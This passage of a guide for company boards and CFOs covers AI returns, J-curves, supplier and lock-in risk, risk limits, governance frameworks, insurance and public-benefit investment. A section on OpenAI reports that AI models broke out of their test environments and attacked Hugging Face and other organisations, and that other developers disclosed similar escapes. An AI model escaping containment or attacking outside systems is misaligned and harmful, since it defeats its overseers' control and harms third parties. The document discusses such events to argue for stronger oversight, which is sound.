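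Light use may partly explain the low averages. *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs* (Kharazian, Simon and Stevens, 2026) linked the AI spending of 21,559 US firms to workforce records. Employment grew by about 10% after adoption at the firms that spent the most, and did not change significantly at those that spent little. The spending may not have caused all of the growth, because companies that expect to grow also have more reason to buy AI. Higher employment also doesn't necessarily mean higher profit. The researchers work for Ramp, which handles companies' payments, and Revelio Labs, which sells workforce data.

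A CFO should be wary of a business case that counts lower payroll as certain, because the evidence on AI and employment is mixed. Yotzov and colleagues cite an estimate, based on records from the payroll company ADP, that generative AI cut the relative employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 by 16% in the most exposed occupations. They also cite a Danish study that found almost no effect on earnings or employment as of 2024. Baslandze and colleagues found that larger companies expect AI to reduce their workforce, while smaller ones expect modest growth.

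Experiments on single tasks, such as customer support and writing, often show much larger gains. In *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, Alex Imas suggests this is partly because researchers often train participants and tell them to use the tool, while employees may not know how to use it well. A company that wants similar gains may have to pay for training as well as the tool.

Consultancies' surveys are the least useful for estimating returns. McKinsey reported that 88% of organisations used AI in at least one part of their business in 2025, while the US Census Bureau put the figure at 18% of businesses that December. Neither figure measures whether the AI paid for itself. McKinsey sells advice on AI and benefits if clients think they are falling behind, but the two figures also measure different things. The Census Bureau's gives a corner shop the same weight as a bank, and weighting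 an earlier Census Bureau figure by employment raised it from 5% to 9%. Babina (2026) argues in *Understanding Firms' AI Efforts and Their Economic Impact* that different measures of AI use can lead to different conclusions.

### Telling a J-curve from a failure

New technology often lowers a company's productivity before raising it above where it started, a pattern economists call a J-curve. Productivity dips while staff learn the technology, old and new systems run side by side, and managers redesign the work. Much of the money spent on this builds know-how that the accounts don't record as an asset, so only the cost is visible at first. *Canaries in the Gold Mine* (Babina, He and Jiang, 2026) traces the productivity gains from AI to this kind of know-how, which companies build up by using AI.

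The main evidence for a J-curve in AI comes from American factories. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used Census Bureau data from 2017 and 2021 and found that productivity fell after factories adopted AI, then rose in the medium term. The losses were real, not just an accounting effect, since factories that adopted AI also held more half-finished goods, spent more on robots and employed fewer workers. Losses were largest at older firms, especially those that dropped structured management practices during the change.

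These findings may not apply to an office that adopts AI agents today. *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (2026), by McElheran and colleagues, reports that only 22.8% of the plants in the Census survey used any AI in 2021. AI was also very different then. The later gains, moreover, went to firms that survived the dip. If 80 of 100 adopters gained 10% and the other 20 went bankrupt, the average gain among survivors would be 10%, but an investor with equal stakes in all 100 would have lost money.

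One of the claims firm's offices, handling 250,000 claims a quarter, might go through a J-curve in which its cost per claim rises from $36 to $40 for two quarters, drops to $38 in the third, returns to $36 in the fourth and then settles at $32. After six months the office is $2 million behind, and a board that judged the investment then would cancel it. After two years the office is $1.5 million ahead.

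But the managers of any failing project can claim it is at the bottom of a J-curve. To make that claim testable, the firm can write down before the project begins how deep the dip should be and when it should end. It can also check which of the extra costs are temporary. The cost of training staff and running two systems at once should end on a known date, but having a person check every decision will cost as much next year. The firm can also start its offices at different times and compare them. If the first office is no better after a year than the second is after six months, the staff have probably stopped learning and the recovery may never come.

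### How much revenue could AI take away?

AI can also reduce what a company earns from its existing products, whether or not the company invests in AI. Software companies are a recent test of how well investors can estimate that loss. Early in 2026, Anthropic launched tools for legal, sales and marketing work, and investors began to worry that companies would build their own software with AI instead of renting it, and that customers with fewer employees would need fewer licences, since many software companies charge per user. The S&P 500 software and services index fell by more than 26% between late January and April, as Sunil (2026) reports in *US software stocks hit 2026 highs as AI disruption fears fade*. By 6 October it had recovered to its highest level since November 2025, and forecasts of the sector's 2026 earnings growth had risen from 13.8% to 20.6%.

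Investors did not regain confidence in every company. By late November, shares in the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks were up 72% and 89% for the year, while Salesforce and Adobe were down more than 30% and Intuit was down 58%, according to Herbert (2026), in *أسهم شركات البرمجيات تنجو من تراجع الذكاء الاصطناعي*, an Arabic version of a Financial Times article. Investors had come to favour companies with large customer bases and data that competitors can't easily copy.

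Salesforce, which sells software for managing customer relationships, shows how hard it is to interpret a falling share price. *The SaaSpocalypse that wasn't* (Henriques, with Jeffrey Sonnenfeld and Steven Tian, 2026) argues that AI agents will make Salesforce more valuable because they need the customer records it holds. It cites yearly revenue from Salesforce's own AI agents, which rose from $100 million to $1.5 billion within 18 months. Some of that may have replaced sales of older products, so total revenue is a better guide. Total revenue grew by 10.8% in the quarter before the most recent one (MarketWatch, *Salesforce earnings will give a status check*, 2026). Factors other than AI also move the shares, which fell by 9.45% in one day in November amid reports of layoffs and a cyberattack (Silverman, *Salesforce Suffers Stock Slide*).

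A share price also reflects profits decades away, so growing revenue doesn't prove that investors were wrong. If investors discount a company's cash flow at 9% and expect it to grow by 5% a year forever, its shares are worth 25 times next year's cash flow. If they cut their growth forecast to 3.6%, the shares lose 26% of their value, even though revenue hasn't changed yet. A strategist whom Sunil quotes expects the real test in the second half of 2027, when more data centres could make AI coding a bigger threat.

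A company can make its own estimate by dividing its revenue according to how AI would reduce it. A hypothetical software firm with $500 million in revenue might expect this by 2029:

| Product | Revenue now | Effect of AI | Revenue lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licences for call-centre staff | $200 million | Customers employ 30% fewer staff | $60 million |
| Simple form-building tools | $80 million | Half the customers build their own, and the rest get 20% off | $48 million |
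| Record-keeping for regulators | $220 million | Customers negotiate 5% off | $11 million |

The firm would lose $119 million, or 24% of its revenue. Most of its costs are fixed, so if it saves only 20 cents for each dollar of lost revenue, its profit would fall by about $95 million. If its profit was $100 million to begin with, about $5 million would be left. The firm would need separate tables for fast and slow AI progress, and its sales staff could check the assumptions by asking ten large customers what they plan to do when their contracts end.

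The estimate also changes the case for investing. Say the firm could launch an AI product that earns $30 million a year but takes $20 million a year from its call-centre licences. The product adds $10 million a year if those licences would otherwise have kept selling, but the full $30 million if a competitor would have taken the $20 million anyway. Comparing the product with today's revenue understates its benefit when that revenue is likely to shrink without it, as the claims firm's did in every scenario where it held back.

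### Supplier prices, lock-in and old equipment

The claims firm's saving of $4 per claim also depends on what its AI supplier charges. Suppose the AI removes $7 of other costs per claim and the supplier's fee is $3. The saving disappears if the fee rises to $7. Fees could fall as suppliers compete, but they could also rise, because today's prices may not cover a supplier's costs (Anthropic's securities filing showed an operating loss in the third quarter of 2026). A maximum price in the contract protects the firm if fees rise, and a right to leave lets it switch suppliers if fees fall, although suppliers will want something in return for these terms.

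Lock-in is the cost of switching suppliers. If switching costs $15 million and the firm will process 30 million claims over the next three years, its supplier can raise the fee by up to 50 cents per claim, or 17%, before switching would save the firm money. If the firm keeps its test cases, instructions and records in a form that any model can use, switching might cost $6 million, and the supplier could raise the fee by only 20 cents. Keeping them in that form would also let the firm adopt a better model sooner, which is what a high $\rho$ means in Tewari's model. However, a system that has to work with several models costs more to build.

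When a company buys its own AI servers, newer chips may make them uncompetitive sooner than it planned. A $10 million set of servers costs $2 million a year if it lasts five years, but $3.3 million a year if it lasts three. If renting the same computing power costs $2.5 million a year, buying is cheaper only when the servers last more than four years (ignoring discounting, power and staff). A company that depreciates the servers over five years but replaces them after three will also have to write off the remaining $4 million at once.

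### If AI spending goes into reverse

Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion to future spending by late October 2026, according to The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out*. The figure includes leases of up to 30 years and some items unrelated to AI. Commitments this large depend on customers buying far more AI than they do now, and investors have begun to doubt that they will. AI spending had already turned cash flow negative at Alphabet, Meta and Amazon, according to ifeng's *纳指100较纪录高点跌20%逼近熊市，8.5万亿美元市值蒸发，芯片股领跌* (2026), citing Bloomberg. Shares in the chip maker Nvidia lost nearly half their value after 6 October and were still down about 34% on 1 December, as AP reported in *Nvidia, other AI stocks rise* (2026).

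When AI shares such as Nvidia's fall, the danger for a customer is that a supplier cuts back or fails. Smaller cloud companies that rent out AI computing are the most exposed. The cost of insuring the debt of one of them, CoreWeave, reached a record in early November, according to Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026). Yet days later CoreWeave reported a 168% rise in quarterly revenue, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks rebound as CoreWeave reignites AI rally* (2026). A company with plenty of customers can still run out of money if it has borrowed heavily to serve them.

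The effect on customers depends on why spending falls. If demand for AI disappoints, data centres will have spare capacity and prices should drop, which helps anyone who hasn't signed a long contract. If lenders or local opposition stop construction while demand keeps growing, computing will become scarce and expensive. The bank UBS estimated that pauses in construction could threaten about 30% of the capacity the US expects to add in 2028, Reuters reported. Capacity would still grow, but perhaps more slowly than demand. A board that expects AI to become cheaper after a crash is therefore assuming that weak demand will cause the crash.

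A customer can lose money directly by prepaying. Suppose a small cloud company offers three years of computing for $12 million upfront instead of $5 million at the start of each year. At a 10% discount rate, the annual payments are worth $13.7 million today, so paying upfront saves $1.7 million. But if the supplier fails after a year and returns nothing, the customer has paid $12 million for a year of computing that would have cost $5 million. The offer is worth taking only if the chance of that failure is below about 19%, and the CFO can compare that figure with the price of insuring the supplier's debt.

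Companies that sell to data-centre builders could lose more than those that only use AI. If the transformer maker gets half its orders from these builders and they cut their orders by 30%, it loses 15% of its sales. It could ask them for larger deposits before it adds a production line for them. The claims firm needs to find out whose data centres run its AI model, since its supplier may be renting from a company that is short of cash. It could also send 5% of its claims through a second supplier to test the switch before it needs to make it.

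## Risk limits, reporting, outside checks and insurance

Stage gates limit how much a company can lose on an AI project that disappoints. They offer much less protection against a system that passes every gate and then goes wrong, and such a failure can cost many times the project's budget.

### Why the average loss misleads

Risk appetite is the kinds and amounts of risk that a board has agreed to accept. A statement such as "we have a low appetite for AI risk" sets no real limit, because nobody could show that the company had exceeded it. A usable statement needs numerical limits, and average loss is a poor measure for setting them.

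Suppose a company uses AI agents to pay invoices and maintain customer records. It has $400 million of capital, the money that absorbs losses before its creditors lose anything. Each year there is a 10% chance that the agents pay $10 million in fake invoices, and a 0.1% chance that they corrupt every customer's records, which would cost $1 billion. Each risk has an average loss of $1 million a year. The company would recover from the fraud within months, but the corrupted records would destroy it. Corrupted records are a tail risk, a loss that is unlikely but large enough to threaten the company's survival.

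Some standard measures even rank the two risks in the wrong order. Many banks use value at risk, the loss they expect to exceed in no more than, say, 1% of years. At that threshold, value at risk is $10 million for the fraud and zero for the corrupted records, because the records have only a 0.1% chance of being corrupted. Shareholders' average loss is misleading too. They can lose only the $400 million, so the corrupted records cost them an average of $400,000 a year, less than half as much as the fraud. That average leaves out the other $600,000 a year, which customers and creditors bear.

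Rare risks also add up. A company facing 20 independent risks, each with a 0.1% chance of ruining it in a given year, has about a 2% chance of failing each year and about 18% over ten years. Nobody can tell a 0.1% chance from a 1% chance for AI agents that have been in use for only a year or two. A board can judge the size of a loss more reliably than its probability, so it makes sense to limit the size.

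### Setting the limits

Say the claims firm could lose $75 million before its lenders took over. It handles 10 million claims a year, or about 40,000 each working day. Its board might set these limits on any use of AI (the figures are invented):

| | Managers may approve | Only the board may approve | Off limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest plausible loss | Under $5 million | $5–25 million | Over $25 million |
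| Time to find and undo a mistake | Under 3 working days | 3–10 working days | Longer, or never |
| Share of claims that stop if one supplier fails | Under 20% | 20–60% | Over 60% |

The strictest column that applies to a use determines who may approve it. At $25 million, the firm could survive two of the largest losses in the same year.

The second row matters because AI can repeat a mistake very quickly. If an update makes the AI wrongly refuse 2% of claims, that is 800 a day. At $500 to correct each one, the firm loses $1.2 million if it notices after three days and $12 million if it notices after 30. Checking a sample of refusals daily would reduce the largest plausible loss without any change to the AI. But some harm can't be undone. The firm can't recall a leaked medical record, and paying a claim late doesn't undo the harm to a patient who skipped an operation. It might reasonably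 let AI approve claims alone but have a person approve every refusal.

The third row covers outages like the one Anthropic's customers had when the company suspended Fable 5. At $40 a claim, the firm bills $1.6 million a day. If 60% of its claims stop for ten working days, $9.6 million of billing stops too. Two tools from different vendors may run on the same model, so the firm has to measure its dependence by model and by data centre. Filling in this row requires a map of the AI tools in use, the data each can reach and who governs them, and Sandlin and colleagues suggest that boards ask management for one.

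### The STAR framework

Limits are useful only if someone tells the board when the company is close to them. *Boards Need to Step Up on AI*, by Robert Maciejko and three co-authors (CLS Blue Sky Blog, May 2026), proposes four questions for a board to ask every quarter. Each question has indicators that management reports and a trigger for referring the matter to the board. The article gives no numbers for the triggers, so the last column adds invented ones for the claims firm.

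| Question | Management reports | Escalate when | For the claims firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| **S**hareholder value thesis: where will AI create or destroy value, who is responsible, and when do we stop? | Where AI produces measurable value, and where spending rises without results | Spending rises but impact stays flat | An office's cost per claim is above $38 in its third quarter |
| **T**hreat parity: are our defences improving as fast as AI-powered attacks? | How well controls keep pace, and where staff use AI without permission | A high-risk system has a gap in its controls | The gap is still open after 14 days |
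| **A**bility: can we carry this out? | Data quality, talent and how deeply staff use AI | Rollouts stall | An office is three months late |
| **R**isk budget: where is AI risk acceptable, where isn't it, and who is accountable? | Approved uses, overrides and incidents | AI is in use somewhere the board has ruled out | AI refuses any claim without a person's approval |

Without numbers, the shareholder-value trigger would go off for every project at the bottom of a J-curve, and directors would soon learn to ignore it. "Stall" is just as vague, and if managers define it, they also control what gets reported to the board.

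Maciejko and colleagues recommend sorting uses of AI into green, yellow and red lanes, similar to the three columns of limits above. They compare AI risk to credit risk, which a good bank manages by pricing loans and holding reserves rather than refusing to lend. This approach works for frequent, modest losses such as the fake invoices, but less well for tail risks. A bank has decades of records on defaults and spreads its risk across thousands of separate borrowers, while a company that runs everything on one model lacks comparable records and has its risk concentrated in that model.

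They would also divide the work among existing committees, with the risk committee overseeing controls, the audit committee the accuracy of disclosures, and the human capital committee the effects on staff. This avoids setting up a new committee, but a batch of wrongful refusals would concern all three, so one director needs to follow each serious incident from start to finish. Otherwise, as Nora Denzel, the lead independent director of the chip maker AMD, says in the article, a company has a policy, a training course and a tool, but nobody can say who is responsible for the outcome or what evidence shows that the controls work.

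### Other frameworks, and whether any of them reduce losses

The four pillars that Sandlin and colleagues set out for the NACD (strategy, capital allocation, risk, and the board's own skills and practices) overlap heavily with STAR. The most practical part of their work is a list of warning signs, which include pilots that started without a definition of success and leaders who won't end failing pilots. Sandlin and colleagues also suggest that 15–25% of pilots is a realistic share to reach full use, though a manager could hit that target by starting only the safest ones.

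Two other frameworks are meant more for the staff who run AI than for directors. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. It has four functions: govern (set policies and responsibilities), map (list the uses and whom they could harm), measure (test them) and manage (act on the results). ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from the same year, sets requirements for a company's whole system of managing AI, and outside auditors can certify that the company meets them. The certificate is much stronger evidence that a company follows a process than that its AI refuses the right claims. The claims firm could use either framework to produce the figures for its STAR report.

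No study appears to compare AI losses at companies that adopted any of these four frameworks with losses at similar companies that didn't. The frameworks are new, and companies rarely publish their losses. Evidence from other fields varies in quality. The British government says organisations with the controls in its Cyber Essentials scheme make 92% fewer cyber insurance claims, but careful organisations are also more likely to join. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) avoided that problem by studying California workplaces that the state had picked at random for safety inspections. Those workplaces later had 9.4% fewer injuries and 26% lower injury costs than similar ones the state had not picked.

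Outside checks can reduce losses, at least when the inspector can impose fines and injuries are common enough to count. A framework that a company applies to itself has neither advantage. Boards probably gain little from agonising over which framework to choose, and more from making sure that somebody independent tests the systems.

### The White House Accord's four layers

The largest AI developers have promised such checks. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the term Trump prefers to artificial intelligence. Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, signed, and so did Elon Musk for xAI and the chief executives of Anthropic (Dario Amodei), Google (Sundar Pichai), Meta (Mark Zuckerberg) and Nvidia (Jensen Huang). webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) gives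 nearly all of the text, which commits each company to four layers:

1. Internal controls that monitor what models can do and how well they follow their developers' intentions, during training and in use. These cover cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and must also stop models from entering other people's systems.
2. An internal team that makes sure the controls work and that someone fixes any faults.
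3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from everyone above and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

The Accord is voluntary. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, notes that it creates no new regulatory requirements, though Trump called it morally binding. The signatories accept that it may make sense to turn the steps into law later. Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start", according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, reports that the companies already had several of the layers in place. Microsoft and Amazon, through which many companies rent their AI, did not sign, so a deployer can't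 assume that its supplier has made these commitments.

A company that only uses AI can copy the design on a smaller scale. It can't monitor how a model trains, but it can log what its agents do, restrict which systems they can access and cap their daily spending. Its internal audit staff can serve as the second layer if they test the controls themselves rather than just read about them. An outside auditor is worth paying for when a use needs the board's approval, but is hard to justify for a tool that drafts product descriptions. The existing risk or audit committee can serve as the fourth layer if its members are independent.

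### The warnings at OpenAI

Layers of protection are less effective when they rely on the same reports. If four layers each miss a serious problem 20% of the time, and they fail independently, all four miss it only 0.16% of the time. But if one serious problem in ten never gets into the reports that the upper layers rely on, the system misses at least 10% of serious problems, however many layers there are.

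OpenAI's recent history suggests this danger is real. Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), which carries a New York Times investigation, describes emails in which two employees told executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to proceed as fast as possible so the models could be released on time. The employees said no extra security followed. Months later, OpenAI's models broke out of their test environments and attacked the AI company Hugging Face and other organisations. The Times published its story on the day Brockman signed the Accord.

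It is hard to know whether the monitoring that the two employees wanted would have prevented the attack, but OpenAI's own account of the incident strengthens the case for it. Sabin (2026) reports in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that the company missed or failed to act on several signs, some weeks earlier, that its models were exploiting security flaws and leaving their test environments. According to 杨 (2026), in *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视*, a spokesperson replied to the Times that OpenAI takes every safety report seriously, has internal channels for raising concerns and has slowed some of its development work. Google, Meta and Anthropic have disclosed similar escapes from testing, so the problem isn't confined to one company's management.

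It also doesn't help much if the board hears a warning but doesn't act on it. *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026), a Reuters story in the Deccan Chronicle, reports that staff had taken concerns to top leaders and the board before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. Some left those conversations convinced that management cared more about keeping up with competitors. Their concerns were about outsiders stealing OpenAI's secrets, not about models getting out, but here too the people who received the warnings had a release date to meet.

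The Accord's fourth layer would fix this only if the committee can hear from staff directly and can stop a release. According to webindia123's report of the text, the committee oversees, receives reports and ensures that the company fixes problems, but it has no explicit power to delay a launch. A deployer can write that power into the committee's terms of reference. The claims firm could also require that any written staff warning about a board-approved use of AI reach the committee's chair within five days, with the executive's reply. The chair would then at least know about any warning that executives overrule, and the quarterly STAR report could include the number of overruled warnings.

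### What outside evaluators are free to do

An evaluator who depends on management for access and permission to publish can fail in the same way as an internal team. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six people from METR, the nonprofit that measures task lengths, roughly the access its own risk assessors have. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) describes the terms. The six have company laptops, desks and internal tools, and Anthropic encourages employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes and can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, privileged legal advice and model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

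That last right is probably the most valuable, because it lets readers distinguish a clean report from one whose worst findings were removed. The terms also address the weak point in the OpenAI story, since an employee whose warning was not acted on could tell an evaluator working nearby. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as evaluators, and anyone who relies on their findings should ask whether those two have the same rights.

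Looser terms would make an assessment much less useful. A developer that could redact anything it considered confidential could remove much more than a short list agreed in advance would allow. A right to delay publication would also make the assessment less useful, because developers replace their models every few months and criticism might appear after customers had moved on to the next version.

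Critics doubt that any of this amounts to a check. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argued in September that METR has too few staff, too little independence, and no authority that Anthropic couldn't withdraw. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people they were auditing would normally have to step aside.

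The terms that Anthropic published a month later answer part of this criticism, since METR can now embarrass the company by publishing problems it finds. They don't address the complaint about authority, because Anthropic still decides whether to release the model. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, but a bank can't dismiss its examiners.

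A company that buys an AI model to deploy should ask which version the evaluator tested, what the developer removed from the report and whether anyone can repeat the tests. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, has similarly said that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). The company should ask the same questions about its own auditor's work and specify in the auditor's contract who may edit the findings before the board sees them.

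### A worked case: AI and encryption

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name the algorithms and are withholding their methods. They say there is no immediate threat to the public, and that the weaknesses don't affect the newer US "post-quantum" standards, which rest on different mathematics. If the claims firm's board met two days later, it would have to act without being able to examine the weaknesses.

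Directors may also have read that AI has weakened the new standards, which is a separate finding. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that Anthropic published research a few days earlier on the mathematics behind two of them, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Anthropic found no practical way to break them but said it was "somewhat less confident" in them over the long run. The firm should therefore switch to the new standards and, at the same time, make its systems easy to switch again, a property security specialists call crypto-agility.

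How urgent is it? A rule of thumb from the cryptographer Michele Mosca is that data is in danger if

$$x + y > z$$

where $x$ is the number of years the data must stay secret, $y$ the years the company needs to change its encryption, and $z$ the years until someone can break the old kind. Attackers can copy encrypted data today and read it later, so secrets that last a long time are already exposed. The firm's medical records might need 20 years of secrecy. If the change takes three years, they are safe only if the old encryption lasts for 23. A password that expires tomorrow needs only the three. Nobody outside a small circle can estimate $z$, but the board can reduce $y$. Finishing in one year instead of three would keep 20 million claims from travelling under the old encryption.

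The board's questions follow from this:

- Where do we use encryption and digital signatures, and which of them protect medical records?
- Has anyone ever stolen encrypted data from us?
- Which devices can't we update?
- When will each of our suppliers switch? (We want the date in writing.)

gHale (2026), in *Push to Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, quotes a security company's chief executive as saying that 95% of the certificates it sees at its customers still use an older method, RSA-2048, and that none are post-quantum. RSA-2048 may not be among the weakened algorithms, but the figure shows how little most companies have done to move to post-quantum methods.

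Three steps are worth bringing forward. The firm can start the inventory this month, because everything else depends on it. It can move the connections that carry medical records to TLS 1.3, the current version of the internet's main encryption protocol, with post-quantum settings. It can also require post-quantum protection in every hardware contract from January, because a router or badge reader with cryptography permanently set at the factory may need to be replaced rather than updated. Internal systems without sensitive data can wait for their normal replacement. Richard Horne, who heads Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, advises most users to take "a measured approach".

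Other organisations' deadlines give some idea of how fast the firm should move. An executive order this year brought the deadline for US federal agencies forward from 2035 to 2030, and Google aims for 2029. Anthropic and OpenAI have brought their own date forward by several years, to the first half of 2027. Because they know what they found, their schedule is evidence that the danger is nearer than their calm wording suggests. But they are bigger targets than a claims processor, so the firm needn't match them on everything.

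Most of the cost is hardware. Suppose 800 devices can't take an update and cost $3,000 each to replace, or $2.4 million in total. If they are halfway through a six-year life, replacing them now wastes about $1.2 million of use. The inventory and testing cost another $0.8 million, but the firm would have to pay for those eventually. If stolen medical records would cost $60 million in compensation and lost clients, early replacement pays for itself on average if it reduces the chance of that loss by two percentage points. The directors don't have to agree on whether it does, because a $60 million loss is far above the $25 million limit they set for cases where the probability is guesswork.

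### Which AI losses insurers cover

Companies might look to insurance to cover losses above the limit. Insurers wrote most business policies before AI agents existed, and many neither mention nor exclude AI, so a claim involving AI falls under whichever policy fits the damage.

| Loss | Policy that may pay | Where cover can fail |
|---|---|---|
| AI wrongly refuses claims and clients sue | Professional liability | AI exclusions |
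| A hacker tricks an agent into releasing records | Cyber | Poor security, or slow repair of known flaws |
| The supplier's model goes down | Cyber, if it includes suppliers' outages | Waiting periods and low limits |
| AI-written advertising defames a competitor | General liability | Generative AI exclusions |
| Shareholders sue over false statements about AI | Directors' and officers' liability | AI exclusions, proven fraud |
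| AI saves less than the company hoped | Usually none | The loss is a business risk |

In January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard wording used by much of the US insurance industry, introduced three optional AI exclusions for general liability policies. The broadest removes cover for injury, property damage and advertising harm arising from generative AI. A second removes cover only for advertising and similar personal harms, and the third applies to liability for products and finished work. Because the exclusions are optional, two companies with policies of the same name may have very different cover.

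The insurer W. R. Berkley went further with an "absolute" exclusion in directors' and officers', professional and fiduciary liability cover for any actual or alleged use of AI. Read literally, the exclusion could remove cover for a lawsuit over a misleading email because a clerk had used AI to draft one paragraph. A CFO who sees such a clause at renewal should try to narrow it to specific systems, or at least ask what another insurer would charge for a policy without it.

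Some specialist insurers now sell the AI coverage that others exclude. The reinsurer Munich Re has insured the performance of AI models since 2018. Armilla, a Canadian company, launched a policy through the Lloyd's of London market in 2025 that covers legal claims and losses when AI underperforms. Such insurers test the model first and agree on a standard. They might then pay if, for example, a chatbot's share of correct answers drops from 95% to 85%. The start-up AIUC links its insurance to an audit. Deutscher reports that AIUC developed the audit framework with several prominent AI companies and more than 250 executives from Fortune 500 companies. If these insurers grow, their claims records could eventually show which controls reduce losses, which none of the frameworks' promoters can show now.

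### Why correlated losses are hard to insure

Insurance works by pooling risks that rarely cause losses at the same time. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 customers, each with a 1% chance a year of a $10 million AI loss. It expects to pay $100 million a year. If the losses are independent, they will exceed $200 million in fewer than one year in 500. The insurer has to hold $100 million more than it expects to pay, and if its investors want a 10% return on that, it can charge each customer about $110,000 before expenses.

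Suppose instead that all 1,000 customers use the same model, and a faulty update either harms every one of them or none. The expected payment is still $100 million, but the insurer now has a 1% chance of having to pay $10 billion. To be sure of paying, it would need an extra $9.9 billion. At the same 10% return, each customer's premium rises to $1.09 million for a policy that pays out an average of $100,000 a year. Few customers would buy it. The insurer has the same problem as the company with the corrupted records, on a larger scale.

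In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Parametrix, a firm that analyses cloud outages, estimated that the crash cost Fortune 500 companies $5.4 billion, of which insurance would cover only 10–20%. Most of the computers were running again within days because the fault was easy to identify. If an AI model used by thousands of companies made subtly wrong decisions, the errors could take months to detect.

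Insurers protect themselves by capping what they pay for events that hit many customers, or by excluding those events. Cover is therefore easier to get for losses a company could absorb than for losses that would ruin it. Policies usually last a year, so an insurer can decline to renew after a bad year while the company still depends on the AI. The claims firm can take some reassurance from a $25 million policy, but should not raise its limit to $50 million because of it. Before it counts on even the $25 million, it should ask its broker what the policy would pay if the same model failed at all other claims processors on the same day.

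## Investing in AI for public benefit

A fault that hits every claims processor on the same day is expensive to insure against, so preventing it would help all of them and their customers. But a company that pays for prevention keeps only a small part of the benefit. Boards receive other proposals like this, such as free security tools and published safety research, and many of them fail the NPV rule.

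### What makes an AI investment beneficial

An AI investment is beneficial if it leaves people outside the company better off than they would have been without it. Investors call this difference additionality. Breitenfellner and Gohm (2025), writing about green finance, describe it as a litmus test for whether an investment has real impact. They note that people who label investments as green often overlook it.

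Suppose a company uses AI to find a drug that will help 20,000 patients a year for 15 years. In its annual report, the company might claim credit for helping 300,000 patients. If a competitor would have found the same drug a year later, the company's contribution is one year of earlier treatment for 20,000 patients.

Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Unpacking the Impact in Impact Investing* distinguishes outputs from outcomes. When a charity hands out bed nets, the nets are the output and fewer malaria cases are the outcome. For a free security tool, downloads are the output and prevented attacks are the outcome. The article also argues that buying shares in a large listed company adds nothing, since other investors would have bought them at the same price. A CFO who moves $10 million of reserves into Nvidia shares therefore funds no AI for the public good.

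Because this definition depends on effects, calling a project commercial, philanthropic or marketing doesn't determine whether it qualifies. Profitable uses of AI can be beneficial, as the drug is, but a chatbot that merely matches a competitor's leaves customers no better off. Philanthropy can achieve nothing if the recipient would have raised the money elsewhere. Marketing aims to change what people think of the company, and one way to spot it is to ask whether the company would still go ahead if it could never mention the project in public.

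| Investment | Return to the company | Return to outsiders | Why outsiders might gain little |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI for drug discovery | High if the drug sells | High | A competitor was close behind |
| Security tools for hospitals | Moderate, through later sales | High | The hospitals would have bought them |
| Shared safety research | Low, since competitors can use it free | Uncertain, possibly very high | Nobody uses it |
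| Internal reliability team | High | Moderate, through fewer mistakes | Customers could easily have switched to a reliable product |

The reliability team should pay for itself, so it needs no special justification. Shared research is harder to justify to a CFO. For example, the bank that published its fraud detection method lost $400,000, while other banks and their customers saved $3 million.

### Whether a company may spend its owners' money this way

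*A Friedman doctrine* (Friedman, 1970) argues that executives work for the shareholders and should generally make as much money as possible within the law and ethical custom. On this view, an executive who spends company money on a social goal is in effect taxing shareholders, customers or staff without having been elected. The executive is also unlikely to know how to spend the money well. For example, someone who runs a bank skilfully may not know which AI research makes the world safer.

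Friedman did not object to good works that profit the company. For instance, a large employer might improve its town to attract staff, though he thought it hypocritical to call this social responsibility. On this view, the bank should turn down the fraud project unless it can find another $400,000 of benefit to itself.

Friedman leaves social problems to government, but AI is developing faster than legislation. He anticipated the objection that some problems are too urgent to wait for politics, and replied that people who make it have failed to persuade their fellow citizens. That is a good reply to an executive with a favourite cause, but it is less convincing when a company's own product causes a harm that no legislature has considered, because voters haven't rejected any proposal to address it.

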